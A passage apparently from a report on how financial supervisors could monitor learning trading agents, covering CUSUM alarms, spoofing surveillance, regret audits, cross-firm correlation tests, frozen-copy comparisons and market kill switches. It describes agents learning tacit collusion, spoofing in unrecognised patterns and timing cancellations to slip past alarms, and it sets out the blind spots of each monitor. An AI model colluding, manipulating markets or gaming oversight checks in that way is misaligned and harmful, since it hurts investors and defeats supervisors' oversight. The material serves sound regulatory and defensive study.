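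A firm testing its own agent won't have its rivals' programs. A supervisor could ask several firms to submit frozen copies of their agents and run them together in one simulated market. The firms would have to trust the supervisor with valuable software, and the copies would go out of date as the agents kept learning. But this would be the only one of these tests in which the agents traded against the rivals they will face in the real market.

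## How can supervisors detect emergent behaviour in live trading?

Supervisors can detect some kinds of emergent behaviour in live trading fairly well, such as a lasting change in how an algorithm trades or an order pattern that resembles known manipulation. Learned collusion is harder to detect because it may involve no sudden change and no suspicious order. The most developed test for it, the regret audit, comes from research on sellers who set prices, and its designers have tried it only in simulations.

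### What the records identify

Two sets of EU records identify the algorithm behind a trade. Under rules known as RTS 22, investment firms report each transaction to their national supervisor by the end of the next working day. The report identifies the person or algorithm that decided to trade and the one that carried out the decision. Under RTS 24, exchanges keep records of every order, including changes and cancellations, for at least five years, and supervisors can demand them. These records contain the same identifiers. A cancelled order never becomes a transaction, so a supervisor looking for spoofing needs the exchanges' records.

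The firm chooses the code that identifies each algorithm. RTS 22 requires a separate code for each program or trading strategy, but an agent that learns online runs the same program while its policy changes, so a firm could keep reporting it under one code. The records also don't show whether the algorithm learns, what reward it learns from or when it last changed. If a client such as a hedge fund uses its own agent to trade through a broker, the records may identify the client and the broker's algorithm but not the client's agent.

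The firm has most of this missing information. It can examine the policy, the log of updates, the reward after each trade and the orders that its own controls blocked. It usually can't tell which rival placed which order, but the supervisor can. MiFID II lets supervisors ask a firm to describe its algorithms' strategies, settings and limits. They could also ask the firm to number each saved version of a learning agent and report when each version began trading.

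### Detecting a lasting change

A single unusual day says little about an agent, but many slightly unusual days in a row may mean that it has learned something. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in 1954, adds up small departures from normal:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far day t's result lies above a fixed baseline, measured in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from building up in S, which never falls below zero. The supervisor investigates when S reaches a chosen level.

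Suppose an agent's spread averaged 2 ticks during a tested baseline period, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.2. The average then rises to 2.2 and stays there, a shift of one standard deviation. With k at 0.5, S rises by an average of 0.5 a day and reaches an alarm level of 5 after about ten days. The last day S was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began.

A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever a day's result is more than three standard deviations above the baseline, would take about 44 days on average to catch the same shift. The CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 930 days and the simpler rule about once in 740, so a supervisor running the CUSUM on 1,000 algorithms would get about one false alarm a day. These figures assume that daily results are independent and normally distributed. Real spreads tend to stay wide for several days in a volatile market, so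 false alarms would be more common.

The baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose the spread widens by 0.002 ticks a day and the supervisor compares each day with the average of the previous 20. That average is about ten days out of date, so x averages only about 0.1, far below k. After 500 trading days the spread has reached 3 ticks, and any alarm before then was mostly due to chance. With the original baseline, S would reach 5 after about 80 days, before the spread reached 2.2 ticks.

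Comparing the agent with a fixed baseline also picks up ordinary changes in the market. The supervisor can adjust for volatility, using the relation between volatility and spreads in the baseline period. Comparing the agent with other market makers also removes the effects of shared conditions, but it would hide collusion if they all widened their spreads together.

An exponentially weighted average updates its estimate of the spread each day, so staff can see how far the spread has moved. The three-standard-deviation rule is better at catching a large jump on the day it happens. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, so it can detect an agent that always quoted two ticks and now alternates between one and three. A CUSUM of the average would miss this change because the average is still two. Bayesian change-point detection estimates how probable it is that the change happened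 on each date, and the supervisor can compare the likely dates with the firm's update log.

None of these methods can identify the cause of a change, so after an alarm the supervisor would ask the firm to follow the diagnostic steps described earlier, starting with the code. The methods also can't detect an agent that was already colluding during the baseline period.

### Spoofing and its false alarms

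Software that monitors for spoofing searches for a sequence of orders, such as a purchase followed within half a second by the cancellation of a much larger sell order. It measures how large the cancelled order was relative to the completed trade, how far it was from the best price, how quickly the cancellation followed and how often the sequence recurs.

Cancellations alone are weak evidence of spoofing. Market makers cancel most of their orders because prices keep moving, and a firm that offers the same shares on three exchanges will cancel two of the offers when the third is filled. The sequence of events is more informative. A market maker that has just bought shares usually wants to sell them, so it has a reason to keep its sell order or move it closer to the market, whereas a spoofer that has just bought has no reason to keep its sell order.

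Even an accurate spoofing alarm would mostly flag honest traders, because spoofing is rare. Suppose a market produces a million order sequences a day, 100 of them spoofing, and the alarm catches 90% of the spoofing and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Supervisors can reduce this problem by judging an algorithm on its whole record. If it cancels a sell order after 80% of its purchases, and comparable market makers do so after 30%, chance is unlikely to explain the difference after a few hundred purchases.

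An agent may also spoof in ways the software doesn't recognise, such as by placing many small orders instead of one large one. If the firm penalises the agent whenever an alarm goes off, the agent might learn to cancel just after the alarm's time limit. A 2026 FCA report, summarised by Mondaq, warns that current systems may fail to recognise manipulation that emerges from the unintended behaviour of several agents. Supervisors can reduce this problem by also checking whether the price moved after the order appeared, whether it returned after the cancellation, and whether the algorithm profited in between.

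### The regret audit

Neither method finds two market makers that have quietly kept their spreads wide for years. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing each firm for regret, the extra profit it would have made by choosing differently against the same actions of its rivals. They use a version called calibrated regret:

R = max over σ of the average of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)]

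In each period, p is the price the firm chose and u(p) is its profit. A replacement rule σ changes the firm's choices, for example by quoting two ticks whenever the firm quoted three, and u(σ(p)) is the profit the firm would have made in that period under the rule. R is the average gain per period from the best such rule.

In the earlier example of two market makers, each earns $14,000 a day when both quote three ticks. Either could earn $18,000 by undercutting the other, if the other's quotes stayed the same, so each has a regret of $4,000 a day. When both quote two ticks, each earns $10,000, and switching to three would earn only $4,000, so the regret is zero. The pair that earns more therefore has the higher regret.

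The audit deliberately leaves out retaliation. An agent that avoids undercutting because its rival would start a price war may be making a sensible long-term choice, but it gives up profit today. Hartline and colleagues count responding well to rivals' current prices as competition, and treat equilibria that depend on the threat of punishment as collusive.

The auditor sets a target regret r, estimates the firm's regret R, and adds a margin of error to the estimate. The firm passes if the total is at most 2r. With a target of 0.5, the limit is 1, so the agent with a regret of 2 fails. Given enough data, a firm whose true regret is at most r will very probably pass, and one whose true regret is at least 2r will very probably fail. A firm whose true regret is between r and 2r may pass or fail.

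A weaker test would compare the firm's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass it. In their example, one seller always charges 0.66. Its rival, which can recognise customers unwilling to pay much, charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the rival more, so it passes the weaker test. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker test fails even without such private information, because one seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm into high prices while both sellers pass.

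### The data a regret audit needs

For every period, the auditor needs the price the agent chose, how much it sold, and the probability that it would choose each price. The EU's records don't include these probabilities, so the firm would have to log them. The 2025 paper proves that an auditor can instead estimate them from how often the agent recently used each price, provided its policy changes slowly.

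The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate what would have happened at other prices, with the same weighting that lenders can use when they approve a few applicants at random. If an agent quotes two ticks 2% of the time, the trades from each of those quotes count 50 times. In the original audit, the agent has to try every price now and then, because the auditor can't estimate the result of a price the agent never uses.

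The 2025 version removes that requirement by assuming the worst about quotes the agent never made. If an agent quotes only two or four ticks, the auditor assumes that a quote of three would have attracted as many trades as a quote of two. If it never quotes below three, the auditor assumes that a lower quote would have won every available customer. A firm can still pass with gaps in its data, but the gaps count against it.

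The amount of data is the main practical obstacle. The audit is guaranteed to work after

T = 2 ln(2m²/e) × (mP/r)² × (1/q + 1)²

periods, where m is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, r the target regret, q the lowest probability with which the agent uses any price, and e the accepted chance of error. With three prices, a target regret of a tenth of the highest price, q at 2% and e at 5%, T is about 28 million. At one quote a second for 8.5 hours a day, that takes 3.6 years. With ten prices and q at 1%, it takes about 220 years. Halving the target regret quadruples the time, a relationship that also appears in the guarantee restated by *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

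This is a worst-case guarantee, so a useful result might need much less data, and some agents produce data quickly because they quote thousands of times a second. But a long record can hide a recent change. If an agent had no regret for two and a half years and a regret of 2 for the next six months, its three-year average would be 0.33, below the limit of 1.

A financial supervisor can obtain the rivals' actual orders, so it may be able to replay them and calculate roughly what a narrower quote would have earned, without waiting for the agent to try one. In the 2025 paper's simulation, the researchers similarly use the rival's prices to check the audit's estimates. The supervisor would still have to guess how many extra customers a narrower spread would have attracted.

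### What a pass or a fail leaves open

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion. Hartline and colleagues accept that a firm may fail because its algorithm optimises badly, but argue that this is no great injustice since better algorithms are available. That argument is weaker in trading, where a market maker may deliberately give up some expected profit to avoid building up a risky inventory. The audit would count the lost profit as regret unless the auditor's measure of profit accounted for the risk.

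The audit also can't separate price triggers from over-pruning, because in both cases the agent passes up a profitable choice. In Tran and Yu's simulated trading market, Q-learning traders held back far enough to cover 86% of the distance from competitive orders to a cartel's. When the researchers forced one to trade harder, it gained the equivalent of 23% of a competitive period's profit, and its rival did not react. An audit with enough data should find regret in these traders, but there was no punishment to remove. The bias toward holding back disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. A supervisor would need a forced-deviation test to tell price triggers from over-pruning.

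Requiring agents to keep exploring may reduce over-pruning, but in the 2025 simulation, sellers that explored 1% of the time throughout still charged above competitive prices.

A pass can be misleading because the auditor doesn't know the firm's costs and uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the firm's regret smallest. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, which is above an example limit of 0.006, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. The seller would therefore pass if the auditor accepted 0.3 as plausible.

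Costs are especially hard to estimate for a market maker, whose main cost is losing money to better-informed traders. This cost changes during the day, but the audit assumes it is fixed. The supervisor could estimate it from how far prices usually move against the firm after a trade, but the firm could reasonably dispute the estimate.

The audit has one advantage over banning communication between algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for a broad class of learning algorithms there are games in which even agents with no calibrated regret pick up useful information from one another's behaviour. They conclude that a law against all implicit exchange of information would prohibit some competitive learning. The proof does not show that every market is such a game,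 but it is a good reason not to treat a link between two agents' prices as an offence in itself.

### Comparing firms with one another

Some harmful behaviour can't be seen in any one firm's data. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. If their bids are unrelated, the higher one averages two thirds. If their bids are always identical, it averages only a half, so the seller earns a quarter less. Each firm's bids are spread the same way in both cases, so testing one firm at a time can't detect the difference, however much data the test uses.

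The regret audit may also miss correlated bidding. Honest bids already contain some variation that looks like regret, and in simulations the correlated bids showed no more of it than honest bids did. Xu and colleagues have not proved that this holds in general.

To find such links, a supervisor can remove the part of each agent's behaviour that public information explains and compare what is left. Two market makers that both widen their spreads on volatile days are probably reacting to volatility. If they also widen them at the same moments on calm days, the cause may be a shared model, a shared data supplier or collusion. Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 20 language models, with three prompts each. In a simulated auction, the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of 0.053 when two agents used the same model, and almost zero when they used different ones.

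A correlation of 0.053 would be very hard to find in a real market. In 24 days of data from auctions for the right to build blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, ordinary pairs of bidders were so strongly correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needed a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. More data would not lower that threshold, because the correlations between ordinary bidders were real rather than sampling noise. Testing every pair of firms would also produce many false alarms. Fifty firms form 1,225 pairs, so a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 61 pairs even if all were innocent.

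Xu and colleagues suggest counting a market's independent decision-makers. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. For ten equal firms, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If four firms use the same agent and the supervisor counts them as one, the index rises to 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22. This identifies markets where one model's behaviour could affect many trades, though it doesn't show that anyone has colluded. To apply it, supervisors would need to know which firms share a model, and the algorithm codes don't show this.

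### Using frozen copies

If a firm runs a frozen earlier version of its agent alongside the live one, a supervisor could ask for the daily difference between their quotes and use it as x in the CUSUM. This removes much of the effect of changing markets, because volatility that widens both versions' quotes equally doesn't change the difference.

The frozen copy should receive the live agent's inventory, or the two will behave differently just because their inventories differ. As in the diagnostic steps, the comparison can also fail if the frozen copy tends to copy its rivals' quotes. The frozen copy is no use as a baseline if it had already learned to collude when it was frozen.

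Supervisors can also use frozen policies to find out how agents would react to events that haven't happened. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), an auditor feeds every possible combination of prices into each firm's policy and records what the firm would do next. The results form a map with an arrow from each situation to the next. In the earlier forced-deviation example, the arrows would run from orders of 8 and 6 to 8 and 8, then to 7 and 7, and then back to 6 and 6.

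The researchers looked for features of these maps that are associated with reward and punishment, such as a situation on many of the routes between others, or a final outcome that many situations lead to directly. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, both features were strongly correlated with the usual profit-based measure of collusion. The method could help when a supervisor doesn't know the firms' costs, but the paper is a preliminary draft and studies sellers rather than traders. In a noisy financial market, the same orders can lead to many different prices, so each situation would need many arrows, each with a probability.

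### What supervisors use in 2026

Published accounts describe much more general tools. The FCA is developing a "market first responder" agent to oversee about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI*. The agent is meant to speed up the search for market abuse in data that grow by a billion rows a day, and to free staff for more complex work. As recently as June 2026, the FCA's chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* only that the regulator was "exploring" the idea.

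The FCA also gave the American software company Palantir a three-month contract to analyse the regulator's internal intelligence, including consumer complaints and reports of suspicious activity, according to City AM's *FCA hands Palantir sensitive data in AI crime push*. Such data might help show what people at a firm knew, but they are unlikely to reveal a strategy that nobody has noticed. Agencies also use tools to monitor communication and firms' exposures, according to Davis (2026) in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, and some of these tools have the same limit.

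The closest existing tool to a cross-firm check is the UK competition authority's Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool. National Law Review reports that it scans public-sector tenders for patterns that may indicate a cartel. None of these accounts describes a supervisor running a regret audit or searching for collusion between learning agents.

Supervisors are also trying to learn more about the systems themselves. ESMA has made firms' use of AI and tokenisation the first focus of a new supervisory priority, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU financial regulator targets AI and tokenisation in new supervision drive* (2026). According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Incident reports could reveal learned strategies that firms find and stop before they show up in market data. But they depend on the firm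 recognising the problem, and an agent that earns steady profits by keeping spreads wide may not look like a failure.

### Stopping the whole market

A supervisor that detects a problem too late to prevent harm may have to limit the damage. In June 2026 Breeden said that having a person oversee every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. Computer Weekly reports that the Bank of England and its partners are considering market-wide controls that would resemble circuit breakers or kill switches. These would go further than a firm's own kill switch, which stops only that firm's algorithms.

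Circuit breakers already exist. For example, US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. A pause gives people time to check their programs and lets buyers return, as seemed to happen when futures trading stopped for five seconds during the Flash Crash.

But the prospect of a halt can reduce liquidity. Traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins, and market makers may withdraw if they fear being left with shares they can't sell. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in its main share index and a full closure after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market paused, reopened and reached the second limit within minutes, and the authorities suspended the system the same day. A learning agent that had traded through several halts might also discover that selling just before them is profitable.

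A kill switch that stopped only AI traders would avoid a complete halt but could remove traders that were still buying. Suppose the order book contains bids for 10,000 shares within five cents of the best price, and learning agents placed the bids for 6,000 of them. A sale of 8,000 shares would push the price down by less than five cents if the agents stayed and by more if they were removed. The supervisor would also need to know which algorithms to stop, and current records don't identify those that learn.

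Milder controls might do less harm. A supervisor could reduce the maximum order size, restrict agents to trades that reduce their positions, or have firms switch to the last tested versions of their agents while continuing to quote. The last option would work only if firms had those versions ready and had tested them in a falling market. None of these controls would help against collusion that keeps spreads wide without causing a crash.

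### Methods compared

| Method | Data needed | Behaviour caught | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a fixed baseline | Daily results for each algorithm | Small but lasting changes, such as wider spreads | Behaviour already present in the baseline period |
| Cancellation surveillance | Every order and cancellation, with times and algorithm codes | Spoofing that resembles known patterns | New patterns, and many false alarms from market makers |
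| Regret audit | Prices, sales, probabilities of each choice and a range of costs | Passing up immediate profit, as colluding agents do | Can't separate punishment from over-pruning or caution, and an inflated cost can hide collusion |
| Cross-firm correlation | Orders from all firms, plus public market data | Herding and coordinated bids or quotes | Ordinary links between firms hide weak coordination |
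| Frozen earlier version | The firm's saved policy and the live agent's inputs | Changes caused by learning | Strategies the earlier version had already learned |
| Strategy graph | Access to all the firms' frozen policies | Planned punishments that have not yet happened | Noisy markets, and agents that keep learning |
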